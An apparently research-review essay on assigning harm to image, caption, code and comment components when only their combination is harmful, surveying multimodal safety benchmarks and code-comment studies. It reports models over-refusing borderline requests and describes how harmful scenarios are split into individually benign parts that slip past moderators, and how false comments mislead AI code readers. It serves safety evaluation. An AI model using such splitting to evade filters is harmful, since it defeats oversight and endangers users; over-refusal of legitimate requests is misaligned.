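# Attributing harm to components when outputs are dangerous only in combination

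## Harm that appears only when parts are combined

Joint harm is harm that a whole output causes but none of its components causes alone. A component is a piece of the output that can be removed separately, such as an image, its caption, a block of code, or the comment above that code. AI systems often combine such components, and when the result is dangerous, people want to know how much each one contributed to the harm. Even with perfect measurements of every component and combination, the obvious ways of dividing the harm give shares that don't add up to the total.

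Few people would object to a photograph of a rooftop or to the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like", but together they suggest that someone is thinking about suicide. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark of image-text pairs, introduces the problem with this example. In the benchmark, the pair is a message from a user to a model, but a model that illustrates and captions a post could produce the same pair itself. Images can also combine in this way without text. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows three pictures that together depict an overdose: scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down.

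A less dramatic form of this harm occurs in software. *LLMCup* (2025), a study of automatic comment updating, gives the example of a comment that still describes a method as returning a list of names after a programmer has changed what the method returns. The code may run correctly, and the comment is an ordinary English sentence, but a developer who believes the comment will misunderstand the code. Such mismatches are fairly common. In *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found 869 references in Linux kernel comments to functions that no longer exist.

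### AND and OR

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, a standard work on what it means for one event to cause another, describes two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. In the version it calls "disjunctive", either match alone would burn down the whole forest. In the "conjunctive" version, both matches are needed, because a single fire would die out before it got far. Halpern's follow-up, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), expresses the two patterns as formulas. If 1 stands for a cause that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the conjunctive fire is the minimum of the two values (an AND gate), so a single 0 prevents it. The disjunctive fire is the maximum (an OR gate), so a single 1 is enough.

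Joint harm follows the AND pattern. The rooftop picture and the sentence are harmful only together. An OR case would be a picture with a hateful slogan painted across it and a caption that repeats the slogan, since each is hateful on its own. A reviewer who checks pictures and captions separately will catch the slogan in either place but miss the harm in the rooftop pair.

The AND pattern is familiar in other fields. Epidemiologists think of most diseases as having several possible sufficient causes, each a "constellation" of components. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* explains that no component in a constellation can cause the disease by itself, yet each makes a necessary contribution. The pattern also appears in how neural networks process idioms. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) gives the example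 of "sit down and take it easy", whose effect on a model's output comes from the words appearing together.

The usual test for a cause is to ask what would have happened without it. In the AND fire, removing either match would have saved the forest, so both arsonists are causes. The test fails for the OR fire because the forest burns whichever match is removed, so neither arsonist counts as a cause. Halpern and Pearl get the right answer by supposing that one match was never lit, then asking whether the other makes a difference.

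Even in the AND case, theorists disagree about what to name as the cause. Under Halpern's definitions, each match is a cause but the pair is not. *What caused what?* (2017) offers a rival quantitative account in which the pair is the cause. This disagreement affects how an evaluator fills in a table with one column for the image and one for the caption. The evaluator could credit each part with everything that depends on it, or credit the pair and leave both columns nearly empty.

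### The harm table

In an invented example, a model produces an image with a caption, and evaluators score the harm from 0 to 100. They score it with neither part present, with only the image, with only the caption, and with both. These four scores make up the harm table, in which v(S) is the score when the set S of parts is present.

| Parts present | Harm |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| Image alone | 5 |
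| Caption alone | 10 |
| Both | 60 |

When the evaluators remove a part, they replace it with a baseline, assumed here to be a blank. The score of 2 is background harm that would occur with no output at all, so the output can't have caused it. That leaves 60 − 2 = 58 points to explain.

One way to explain them is to start from nothing and add a single part. Adding only the image raises the harm from 2 to 5, a standalone contribution of 3. Adding only the caption raises it from 2 to 10, a standalone contribution of 8. These contributions sum to 11, less than a fifth of the 58.

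The other obvious way is to start from the complete output, remove one part, and measure how much the harm falls. That drop is the part's but-for contribution. Removing the image reduces the harm from 60 to 10, so the image's but-for contribution is 50. Removing the caption reduces the harm from 60 to 5, so the caption's is 55. These contributions add up to 105, nearly twice the total harm of 60.

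Both calculations are correct. Of the 58 points, the image alone adds 3, the caption alone adds 8, and the other 47 appear only when both are present. Standalone contributions leave out the 47, so their sum is 47 too low. But-for contributions count the 47 twice, once for the image and once for the caption, because removing either one eliminates them, so their sum is 47 too high. These 47 points are the interaction, v(both) − v(image) − v(caption) + v(neither), and they make up most of the harm in the invented case.

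Real harm tables behave the same way. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) includes one from a study of men in Taiwan. Compared with men who neither smoked nor chewed betel quid, the death rate from oral cancer was 2.09 times as high among men who only smoked, 3.81 times as high among those who only chewed betel quid, and 9.49 times as high among those who did both. The table below compares these figures with the invented case and three extreme patterns.

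| Case | Neither | First part | Second part | Both | Harm to explain | Standalone sum | But-for sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and caption | 2 | 5 | 10 | 60 | 58 | 11 | 105 |
| Pure AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Pure OR | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Parts simply add | 2 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Smoking and betel quid | 1 | 2.09 | 3.81 | 9.49 | 8.49 | 3.90 | 13.08 |

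The standalone contributions and the but-for contributions each sum to the total harm only when the parts' effects simply add. In the pure AND case, each part's standalone contribution is zero and its but-for contribution is the whole harm. In the pure OR case, the reverse is true. The image and caption are close to pure AND. The oral cancer figures are further from it, because betel quid nearly quadruples the death rate even without tobacco.

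One option is to report the interaction as a separate item. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a review of the medical evidence, does this with a well-known study of American insulation workers. It splits a relative risk of 53 for smokers exposed to asbestos into 1 for the base risk, 10 for smoking, 4 for asbestos and 38 for the two acting together. These add up to 53, but the largest item belongs to neither exposure alone, so the split won't satisfy someone who has to say how much of the cancer to attribute to asbestos.

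### Why anyone needs shares

People divide harm among components to decide what to filter, what to retrain, whether to release a model, or who is responsible for the damage. There is little reason to expect one set of shares to suit all four decisions.

Epidemiologists have faced a version of this problem for decades. Their attributable fraction is the proportion of a disease's burden that they attribute to a risk factor. Some researchers use it to assess how much of a disease they understand. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* recounts how an attributable fraction of about 25% for the major breast cancer risk factors has led people to infer that the other 75% is not understood. A health ministry planning a campaign would instead use the fraction to forecast how many cases the campaign would prevent. The first use is riskier when causes interact, because subtracting the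 fraction from 100% then doesn't give the share due to other causes. Lee and Wu cite global estimates for five risk factors for esophageal cancer whose fractions add up to 115.8%, which would leave a negative share for all other causes.

A filter is an intervention, so but-for contributions are the natural way to assess it. In the invented case, blocking the caption removes 55 of the 58 points and blocking the image removes 50. Adding these figures would count the harm that requires both parts twice. Lee and Wu make the same point about betel quid. Their method assigns 18.5% of oral cancer deaths among Taiwanese men to chewing alone and 27.1% to its interaction with smoking, and they note that a fully successful campaign against chewing would prevent both, a total of 45.6%. By the same calculation, a campaign against smoking would prevent 46.8%, and the two campaigns together would prevent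 65.3%, well below the sum of their separate effects.

But-for contributions don't account for the harmless content a filter would also block. Blocking every rooftop photograph would remove many harmless ones, so a platform might prefer to block only the pair. Existing tools give limited help with this. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a moderation model that reports, when relevant, which types of input triggered each category of harm. The report identifies the image, the text or both, but doesn't split the score between them. These scores can also mislead anyone who uses them to build a harm table. According to OpenAI's moderation guide, the hate and harassment categories cover text only, and an image sent without text scores 0 on them. The "image alone" entry for a hateful pair would therefore be 0 whatever the picture showed.

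It matters more in retraining that the shares add up to the total harm. Suppose one model draws the image, another writes the caption, and the developer wants to penalise each for its part in the result. Penalties based on standalone contributions would total 11 points for 58 points of harm, and penalties based on but-for contributions would total 105. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which turns the performance of a team of language models into training signals for each member, uses the Shapley value partly for this reason. The Shapley value averages a member's added effect over every order in which the team could be put together, and its shares always sum to the total. An agent that makes the team's result worse can receive a negative share. It is less clear whether shares that sum correctly also train the right behaviour, since an image model might learn to avoid rooftops,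 which would be useless.

A developer may not need to assign shares of the harm to each component when deciding whether to release a model. If one model produces both the image and the caption, its developer can decide based on the combined harm of 58 points. Shares become relevant when the model produces only captions and the images come from somewhere else. Releasing the caption model then adds 55 points of harm if suitable images are already available, and 8 if they are not. Both figures come from the same harm table, so choosing between them requires knowing what images are available outside the model.

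Then there is the matter of who answers for the harm. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, are concerned with AI agents assembled from parts that different companies supply, where each part can pass its own safety review and the assembly can still break the rules. They define a party's causal contribution as

κ = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ],

where ω is the harmful event, τ is the actual course of events, and τ₋ₚ is the same course with party p's decisions removed or neutralised. This is a but-for contribution measured in probabilities. Hu and colleagues then make each party's responsibility proportional to κ, provided the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and require all the responsibilities, plus a remainder for institutions such as regulators, to sum to 1.

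If we read the scores in the invented case as percentage chances of harm and suppose that a different company made each part, the contributions are 0.50 and 0.55. If institutions bear no responsibility, the image's maker bears about 48% and the caption's maker about 52%. But the definition fixes only the ratio between these two shares, and institutions bear whatever the individual parties leave over. Shares of 24% and 26%, with the other half for institutions, would therefore fit the formulas equally well. The foreseeability condition can also override this calculation. If the image's maker could not have anticipated the caption, it bears no responsibility, despite its contribution of 0.50.

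European lawmakers are still debating this question. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system. The European Union does have a directive on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). According to the European Parliament's summary, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the damage, and so is the maker of a defective component that caused the defect, if the product's manufacturer controlled the component's integration. An image generator that works exactly as its maker intended hardly seems like a defective component. However, the test for a defect includes the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people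 are likely to use with it, so a company that should have foreseen the caption might still be liable for harm caused by the image and caption together.

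## Establishing that each part is benign and the whole is not

To fill in a harm table, graders (people or AI models) usually label the image, the text and the pair "safe" or "unsafe" rather than scoring each from 0 to 100. The evaluator then looks for unsafe pairs whose image and text were each labeled safe. Evaluators usually leave the "neither" entry unlabeled because they assume its harm is zero.

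Labels are easier to collect than scores, but they can mislead. In the invented case (5 for the image, 10 for the caption, 60 for the pair), a cutoff of 30 correctly gives safe, safe, unsafe. If each part had scored 29 and the pair 56, the labels would be the same, although the parts' effects simply add (29 + 29 − 2 = 56) and the interaction is zero. A stricter cutoff causes the opposite mistake. With a cutoff of 8 and the original scores, the caption counts as unsafe by itself, so the pair is left out of the dataset despite its 47 points of interaction.

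### Swapping one part

Douwe Kiela and colleagues at Facebook released Hateful Memes, a dataset of 10,000 memes, in 2020. A classifier that reacts to slurs or hate symbols can do well on many memes without relating the picture to the words. To make this harder, the dataset includes "benign confounders", which are copies of a hateful meme with either the picture or the words replaced so that the result is harmless. A mild example from the paper puts the line "look how many people love you" over a picture of an empty desert. Replacing the desert with a cheering crowd, or the line with a remark about the heat, removes the insult.

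Confounders work because they make the same caption appear in the dataset with both labels. A classifier that uses only captions has to label both memes the same way, so it gets one wrong. The same is true of a classifier that uses only pictures.

Not every meme in the dataset tests joint harm. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) lists five types: hateful only in combination, hateful because of one part, made harmless by a new image, made harmless by new text, and harmless from the start. A good overall score could therefore hide poor results on the memes that are hateful only in combination.

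In the original tests, where guessing would have scored 50%, image-only models scored about 52% and a text-only model about 59%. The best model that used both image and text scored just under 65%, only about six points more than the text-only model, while people scored about 85%.

Fair comparisons with today's leading models are harder to find. *GatedCLIP* (2026) uses Hateful Memes, but its model is small and got only 59% right. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested some of the strongest general models available in April 2026, but on a different collection called HarMeme. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, classified 79% of 354 memes correctly, while Kimi K2.6 barely beat chance at telling harmful memes from harmless ones. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) suggests that combining the parts still helps, since models that used both did better on Hateful Memes and two other sets. However,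 one of those other sets had many duplicates shared between its training and test data, which lets a model recognise a meme without understanding it.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined the parts. Chowdhury and colleagues found that LLaVA, an open model, correctly called a misogynistic meme hateful but justified this with a phrase that wasn't in the meme.

### Labelling both parts and the pair

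VLSU, the benchmark with the rooftop example, uses direct labels instead of swaps. Palaskar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro propose subjects, found real photographs of them, and had a model write text for each one. Graders then labeled the image, the text and the pair separately, for 8,187 pairs in 15 categories of harm. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", they could choose "borderline" for material that touches on a harmful subject without promoting it, such as a history question about genocide. A model should answer borderline requests and refuse unsafe ones.

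Three labels for each of three judgements allow 27 patterns, of which 17 appear in VLSU. None of the 17 has unsafe text that becomes safe or borderline when the image is added. Hateful Memes deliberately includes such cases, because a different picture can make an offensive caption harmless. The difference may arise because VLSU's texts are mostly messages to a model, and a picture seldom makes a plainly malicious request acceptable.

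When models had to choose among the same three labels, their accuracy was about 90% if the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but between 20% and 55% if the image and text were each safe and the pair was unsafe. Random guessing would score 33%, so the weakest model did worse than chance on these pairs, presumably because the two safe parts made it more likely to answer "safe".

The 20–55% range probably rests on only a few dozen examples. Palaskar and colleagues measured agreement by comparing graders two at a time, and only 126 of these comparisons involve safe-safe-unsafe items. Most items had three graders, and therefore three comparisons, so there were perhaps 40 such items. With 40 items, the margin of error around an accuracy of 40% is about plus or minus 15 points. That can't plausibly explain a gap of 35 points or more, but it makes rankings of individual models on this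 pattern unreliable. The graders had little trouble with safe-safe-unsafe items, with two graders agreeing 82.5% of the time, compared with 64.5% when the image was safe and the text unsafe.

In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly when it saw each alone. In the other 66%, it had misjudged at least one part. Palaskar and colleagues conclude that models cannot reason about the combination. The 34% figure is some evidence for this, but it covers errors on all the patterns, including those where the only dispute is whether a pair is borderline or unsafe. A model could understand such a pair and still disagree with the graders about its severity.

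Prompting models to describe the image, then analyse the text, then assess the two together helped some of them. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51% to 57%, but the stronger models barely changed or got slightly worse.

Recognising joint harm is also of limited use if a model refuses everything else. Palaskar and colleagues tested this by giving two models contrasting instructions:

| Model and instruction | Borderline pairs refused | Unsafe pairs refused |
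|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, told to be harmless | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1.5, told to be helpful | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, told to be harmless | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, told to be helpful | 30.7% | 57.5% |

The instruction that stopped Gemini 1.5 from over-blocking also led it to answer nearly half of the unsafe pairs. Qwen, by contrast, got worse on both kinds of pairs when told to be helpful, refusing more of the borderline ones and fewer of the unsafe ones. Two models, one of them from 2024, are too few to show how common either pattern is.

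A dataset without harmless items can't measure over-blocking. SIUO ("Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output") and MSTS, two smaller sets, contain only pairs whose parts are safe separately but unsafe together. On MSTS, the open model GLM-4.1V scored 99.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 49.5%. On VLSU, with borderline pairs counted as safe, GLM-4.1V scored 40.8% and Haiku 81.6%. Only a third of VLSU's pairs are unsafe, so a model that flagged everything would score 33% there and 100% on MSTS. GLM-4.1V's MSTS score probably reflects its tendency to flag things more than its grasp of joint harm.

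### Splitting a scene across several images

Lv and colleagues, whose three pictures of an overdose appeared earlier, left out text and made each picture a component. They used language models to write harmful scenarios in seven risk categories and break each into visual cues, one per picture. Each picture had to be benign by itself, and the sequence had to convey the original scenario. Image generators then drew the pictures. Together with some relabelled sets from existing collections, these made up 1,434 unsafe sets, which the team matched with an equal number of safe ones.

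Three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the sets, and their label stood only if all three agreed. The models often disagreed, so the team also recruited four annotators with PhD-level training, two of whom reviewed each set. The annotators had to inspect every picture in isolation before judging the sequence, because someone who already knows the story will find it hard to judge a picture of an empty medicine bottle on its own. Having different people judge the parts and the whole would be better still, since an annotator who reaches the second picture in a set has already seen the first.

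The test data had 287 unsafe and 287 safe image sets. Commercial moderation services take one image at a time, so Lv and colleagues joined each set into a collage for them. They tested the general models with both separate images and collages.

| System | Unsafe sets caught, separate images | Safe sets passed, separate images | Unsafe sets caught, collage | Safe sets passed, collage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
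| OpenAI moderation | – | – | 16% | 97% |
| Baidu moderation | – | – | 22% | 97% |
| Alibaba moderation | – | – | 10% | 95% |
| Tencent moderation | – | – | 30% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 94% | 59% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 81% | 71% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 67% | 64% | 91% |

The collage format explains some of the services' poor results, since all three general models also caught fewer unsafe sets with it. But the models still caught 59% to 71% of them, so most of the gap must have another cause. A likely one is that the services check for explicit signs of harm, and the pictures have none.

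Claude Opus 4.6 caught the most unsafe sets but passed only 67% of the safe ones, flagging the other 94. With collages, it caught far fewer unsafe sets and passed nearly all the safe ones. Its overall accuracy fell only from 81% to 78%, so the format seems to have mainly changed the model's threshold for flagging a set. The detection rate alone, without the matching rate for safe sets, would not have shown this.

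The three general models may also have had an advantage, because they helped choose the labels. Where all three agreed on a set and nobody overruled them, they were likely to give the same answer in the test and be marked right. Lv and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, MiShield, which caught 92% of the unsafe sets and passed 90% of the safe ones. It learned from data made the same way as the test, so it might do worse on real posts.

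### When one part gives the answer away

A dataset measures joint harm only if a model can't get the answer from one part. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CSR-Bench*, describe the failure as a "unimodal shortcut". If V is the image, T the text and R the model's response, a model takes a shortcut when P(R | V, T) is roughly equal to P(R | T) or to P(R | V), so that the other part makes no difference. To avoid this, they look for pairs in which each part has a low risk and

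Risk(V, T) ≠ Risk(V) + Risk(T).

If the background risk is zero, this is the same as requiring an interaction other than zero.

Benchmark designers can create a new shortcut while trying to remove an old one. VLSBench, another image-text benchmark, leaves out unsafe-looking text so that models have to look at the picture. According to Palaskar and colleagues, this produces pairs in which the image is unsafe, the text is safe and the combination is unsafe. A model can get these right from the picture alone, so they test whether it understands pictures.

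The natural check is to hide one part and run the test again. If a model scores 85% with both parts and 80% with only the text, the image adds only five points, and most of the test is a poor measure of joint harm. The original image-only and text-only scores on Hateful Memes are this kind of check.

The "text-only controls" in CSR-Bench combine both parts rather than testing each alone. Liu and colleagues used Gemini to put the image's content into words and merge it with the user's question in a single sentence. In the rooftop case, such a sentence would mention both the rooftop and the falling. The control therefore tests whether a model handles the same content differently when it arrives as text. Of 13 models, 12 were less safe with the image, by up to 13.8 points.

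This helps to explain why a model fails. A model that misses the danger even in the merged sentence doesn't recognise it as a danger, while one that misses it only with the image has trouble using the picture. The control can't show whether the original question is enough to reveal the harm, because the model never sees that question by itself. The missing check is also hard to automate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that asking a multimodal model whether an item needs both parts relies on the same ability that the benchmark is meant to test.

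Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MTMCS-Bench*, made similar text-only versions of three-turn conversations about a photograph. The two stronger of the three models they compared, Llama 3.2 90B and Claude Opus 4.5, were more cautious with the image than with a description of it, which is the reverse of the usual result in CSR-Bench. The two studies used different models, types of conversation and scoring, so it is hard to say which difference explains the reversal.

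MTMCS-Bench also has something close to benign confounders. Each unsafe conversation has a safe twin with the same photograph and only one turn changed, so a model can't tell the two apart from the photograph alone. In one pair about hikers at the edge of a cliff, both conversations begin with the same two questions, and the safe one ends by asking about safety equipment. In the benchmark's other design, the unsafe conversation begins with an openly harmful aim, so it isn't a case of joint harm as defined here.

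A model can also take a shortcut by learning which dataset an item came from. In *ShieldVLM*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,100 image-text pairs that are harmful only in combination, many of them made by splitting a harmful scenario between a picture and a sentence. They then trained a model to detect such pairs, but took the safe examples from other datasets, including ordinary captioned photographs, so the model could succeed partly by telling the datasets apart. When they retrained it to give only a label, with no reasoning, its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 84.2% on joint harm and from 89.2% to 83.7% on outside data with more explicit harm. Cui and colleagues suspect that the model had picked up superficial patterns. Confounders made from the harmful items themselves are less open to this problem.

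Their results still show how much harder joint harm is to detect than explicit harm. GPT-4o correctly classified 92% of explicit posts, drawn from Hateful Memes and a Twitter dataset, but only 75% of posts in the joint-harm test. The accuracy of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 81% to 50%. Half the posts in the joint-harm test were safe, and the service scored 50% because it passed nearly every post, safe or harmful.

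### What a model is shown and what it produces

Nearly all these datasets give a model an image and text from someone else and test how it classifies them or replies. A separate problem is how often a system that illustrates and captions its own posts creates harmful combinations itself. Skill at spotting harmful pairs may not predict this rate, because a model that reliably spots them may still produce them, and the rate also depends on how often the model has occasion to do so.

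*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. It has 6,802 test cases for models that can both read and generate text and images, covering seven tasks such as editing a photograph, merging two pictures or answering a question about an image. In the tasks with several inputs, each input looks harmless alone, and the danger comes from combining them. GPT-5 produced harmful output in 35% of the picture-merging cases but in only 6% of the cases where both input and output were text.

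Lee and colleagues define a task in a way that would allow output combining pictures and text, but each of the seven tasks produces only one or the other. Although the inputs are harmful only in combination, the output is harmful on its own, so a grader can see what is wrong with the merged picture by looking at it.

*FVH-Bench* (2026) covers 11 image generators that combine text, graphics and layout in one picture, such as a diagram or a record. Its 669 prompts test whether the picture would help someone do something dangerous or deceptive, and the generators rarely refused. The words and graphics in such a picture are arguably components, but the benchmark scores the picture as a whole. Filling in a harm table would require erasing either the words or the graphics and judging what remained.

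In the dialogues in Cui and colleagues' dataset, a user supplies an image and a question, a model writes the answer, and graders judge all three together. In one example, the answer gives advice on recording in a cinema. These dialogues were the hardest items in the test. ShieldVLM classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 89% of posts and 91% of user prompts, and GPT-4o classified 57% of the dialogues correctly.

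A fuller test would have one model generate both an image and a caption in response to ordinary requests. Graders would then score each part alone and the two together, and harmless outputs would stay in the sample. UniSAFE and the other datasets described here don't do this. The requests need to be ordinary because a collection built to contain joint harm can't show how often it arises in normal use. The existing scores therefore leave open whether such harm is common enough to deserve its own safeguards or so rare that explicit harm remains the bigger worry.

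### Who decides that a part is benign

All these results depend on somebody's judgement that a part is harmless alone. In VLSU, one of the researchers labelled every image. The 225 graders who labelled the text and the pairs were corporate employees in the United States and the European Union. Palaskar and colleagues collected no other demographic information, reasoning that their quality control should minimise bias. Two graders gave the same label 87% of the time, which shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, but people elsewhere might still disagree with the guidelines. The other teams used even narrower groups. Lv and colleagues' four annotators had backgrounds in computer science and AI, and Cui and colleagues relied on themselves and their colleagues.

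Whether a combination is harmful can depend on the audience, as one of Cui and colleagues' examples shows. Bringing chrysanthemums to a wedding seems kind to many people but is deeply offensive in cultures that associate the flowers with mourning. A picture of the flowers and a sentence about a wedding would therefore each be safe for both audiences, but the combination would be unsafe for one of them. The judgement of a single part can also depend on the audience. If a caption uses slang that only a hate group and its targets understand, an outside grader may call it benign while the targets recognise it as a threat. For them the caption is harmful with or without the picture, so the interaction between caption and picture may be small.

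Researchers may also disagree about what counts as safe. Palaskar and colleagues describe the images in VLSBench as unsafe, yet Cui and colleagues took 430 items from VLSBench after checking that both parts were safe. These may be exceptions, since VLSBench has 2,241 items and the check was meant to find suitable ones. But the two teams could also disagree about some of the same images, and a dataset's summary statistics wouldn't show this.

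Some text seems benign only because it is incomplete. One of the unsafe pairs in VLSU has the text "What is this typically used for?" Without the picture, a grader has to judge the question without knowing what "this" refers to. They will call it safe if they imagine a kitchen gadget, but might not if they imagine a weapon.

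## Code and comment, where the harm passes through a reader

Comments don't change how a program runs, so a comment can do harm only through a reader who believes it and then approves faulty code, calls a function wrongly or introduces a bug. That reader may be a person or an AI coding agent. Graders can label a meme hateful by looking at it, but the harm of a misleading comment depends on how many readers rely on it and what they do next. The harm table for code and comment therefore needs an outcome measured on readers, such as the share who make a particular mistake.

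### A correct function with an old comment

Suppose a shop's software has a function that returns the total of an order, with the comment "Returns the total before tax." A programmer later changes the function to include tax, as the shop wants, but forgets to update the comment. The function is correct and passes its tests. The comment is an ordinary sentence that was true before the change. But another programmer who relies on the comment will add tax again, and customers will pay it twice.

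To measure this, an evaluator could ask four groups of 100 programmers to write an invoice page that uses the function, then count how many in each group get the tax wrong. The baseline for the code is its earlier version, because removing the code would leave the programmers with no function to use. The baseline for the comment is no comment. The numbers are invented.

| Parts present | Function | Comment | Programmers who get the tax wrong |
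|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Old | None | 10 |
| Code alone | New | None | 10 |
| Comment alone | Old | "before tax" | 2 |
| Both | New | "before tax" | 60 |

Fixing either part removes the harm. Restoring the old function reduces the errors from 60 to 2. Deleting the comment reduces them to 10, and rewriting it to match the new function would presumably reduce them to about 2. Because the shop wants the new function, it makes sense to repair the comment, even though the function has the larger but-for contribution (58 errors, against 50 for the comment). Automatic tools can fail at this repair. In the example from *LLMCup*, two existing tools rewrote an outdated comment but left the old return value in it.

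The interaction is 60 − 10 − 2 + 10 = 58, which is more than the 50 points of harm to explain. The excess comes from the comment's standalone contribution, which is −8 because the comment prevents mistakes when it appears next to the function it was written for.

The table changes if the baseline is the rewritten comment instead of a blank. The "neither" entry is then the old function with the comment "Returns the total including tax", which is also a mismatch and might mislead 60 programmers too. The harm to explain would be 60 − 60 = 0, because the damage comes from a mismatch between code and comment, and two of the four combinations are mismatched.

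Counting disagreements between code and comments doesn't measure how the comments affect readers. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that comments generated from buggy code don't help AI models fix the bug and can mislead them. These comments may match the code exactly, including the bug. A comment written before the bug appeared would probably be more useful because it would disagree with the code.

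### Do bugs follow stale comments?

In *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of harm in the histories of eight Apache projects written in Java. They traced bugs from the commits (saved sets of changes) that fixed them back to the commits that introduced them. They sampled these bug-introducing commits and an equal number of others, then compared each with every commit from the previous seven days to find methods that had changed. Finally, they used GPT-3.5 to check whether each method's comment still matched its code.

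A changed method had 1.52 times the odds of belonging to a bug-introducing commit when its comment didn't match the code. With a 14-day window, the ratio was 1.14. Radmanesh and colleagues conclude that most of the harm from a mismatch comes soon after it appears.

The histories can't establish that the mismatch caused the bugs. Programmers in a hurry may neglect comments and also write more bugs. A more serious problem is that GPT-3.5 compared the comment with the code in the bug-introducing commit. A new bug in a well-documented method makes the code disagree with an accurate comment, so in some cases the bug may have caused the mismatch.

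The figures also contain errors. Two sets of totals for the seven-day window give different ratios, 1.42 and 1.52. For one project, the printed ratio is 2.44 but the printed counts give 0.24. If the counts are right, two of the eight projects show the opposite association.

### Human reviewers

Experimenters can avoid the problem of cause and effect by controlling which comment each reader sees. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that checks whether the function's result is right. Every function had a correct assertion and an incorrect one. Each assertion appeared either without a comment or with a comment that described it exactly, too strictly, too loosely or wrongly.

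The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, so about half of the incorrect assertions would have passed review. Only 10% of the programmers spotted the incorrect assertion for a function that finds the elements two lists share.

Comments didn't improve accuracy overall, and even exact ones gave no significant benefit. Comments that were too loose, because they left out one of the assertion's conditions, seemed to reduce accuracy, which was 54.3% with them and 62.7% with no comment. The odds of a correct judgement with a loose comment were 0.58 times the odds with an exact one. Yet the programmers were more confident with loose comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5).

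This pattern is worrying for code review, but the evidence is thin. The comparison with exact comments only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.037), and each type of comment had only about 140 responses. Kaufman and colleagues report no such drop for plainly wrong comments, perhaps because an incomplete description is harder to catch than a false one.

The experiment varies both parts, but it doesn't produce a harm table like the one for the tax function. Each assertion had its own set of comments, so the exact comment on a correct assertion differs from the exact comment on an incorrect one. The tax example needs the same comment next to two versions of the code.

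Comments may also affect whether people use the code. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, had 173 programmers attempt a JavaScript problem, then gave them an AI-written solution with or without comments. The comments significantly affected how closely the programmers' final code resembled the AI's, whatever their expertise. The study didn't vary whether the comments were true. If comments encourage people to adopt code without helping them judge it, false comments could spread faulty code further, but neither experiment tested this directly.

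### AI models as readers

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) added false comments to working code and asked 17 models to predict its output. False descriptions of the code lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on average, and plausible but wrong hints lowered it by 11.1. Telling GPT-4o to ignore comments barely helped when it answered immediately. On one set of questions, its accuracy was 64.5% without false descriptions, 45.7% with them, and 45.9% when it was also told to ignore comments.

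False descriptions reduced accuracy by an average of 24% of its original value, or 15% when the models reasoned step by step. Reasoning didn't protect every model from wrong hints. On the same questions, o3-mini lost 28 points at its high reasoning setting, while DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one. All these models are well behind current ones, so the sizes of the drops are mainly of historical interest.

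In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) made three versions of each of 45 short Python snippets. In the original, the code agreed with its comment and names. In the second, they changed a word in the comment or a name, such as "even" to "odd". In the third, they instead changed what the code did, which Lam and colleagues never did. The conflicts made four small open models worse at predicting outputs and at writing tests. A test that follows a wrong comment can do lasting damage, because it rejects correct code.

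These versions fill three of the four cells, leaving out the one where both the text and the code change so that they agree again. Without that fourth version, an evaluator can't calculate the interaction or check whether the "odd" version is simply harder. Abdelsalam and colleagues required every example to cause a conflict for at least one of their four models, which probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary code.

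Newer models often notice when code and documentation disagree, but they detect faults in the documentation more often than faults in the code. In *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts*, Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain (2026) took 456 Java methods and put faults into the documentation, the code, or both. They asked seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to look for inconsistencies. The models raised false alarms on 6% to 39% of the unaltered methods. Detection rates exceeded the false-alarm rate by 55 to 77 percentage points for faults in the documentation, but by only 14 to 43 for faults in the code.

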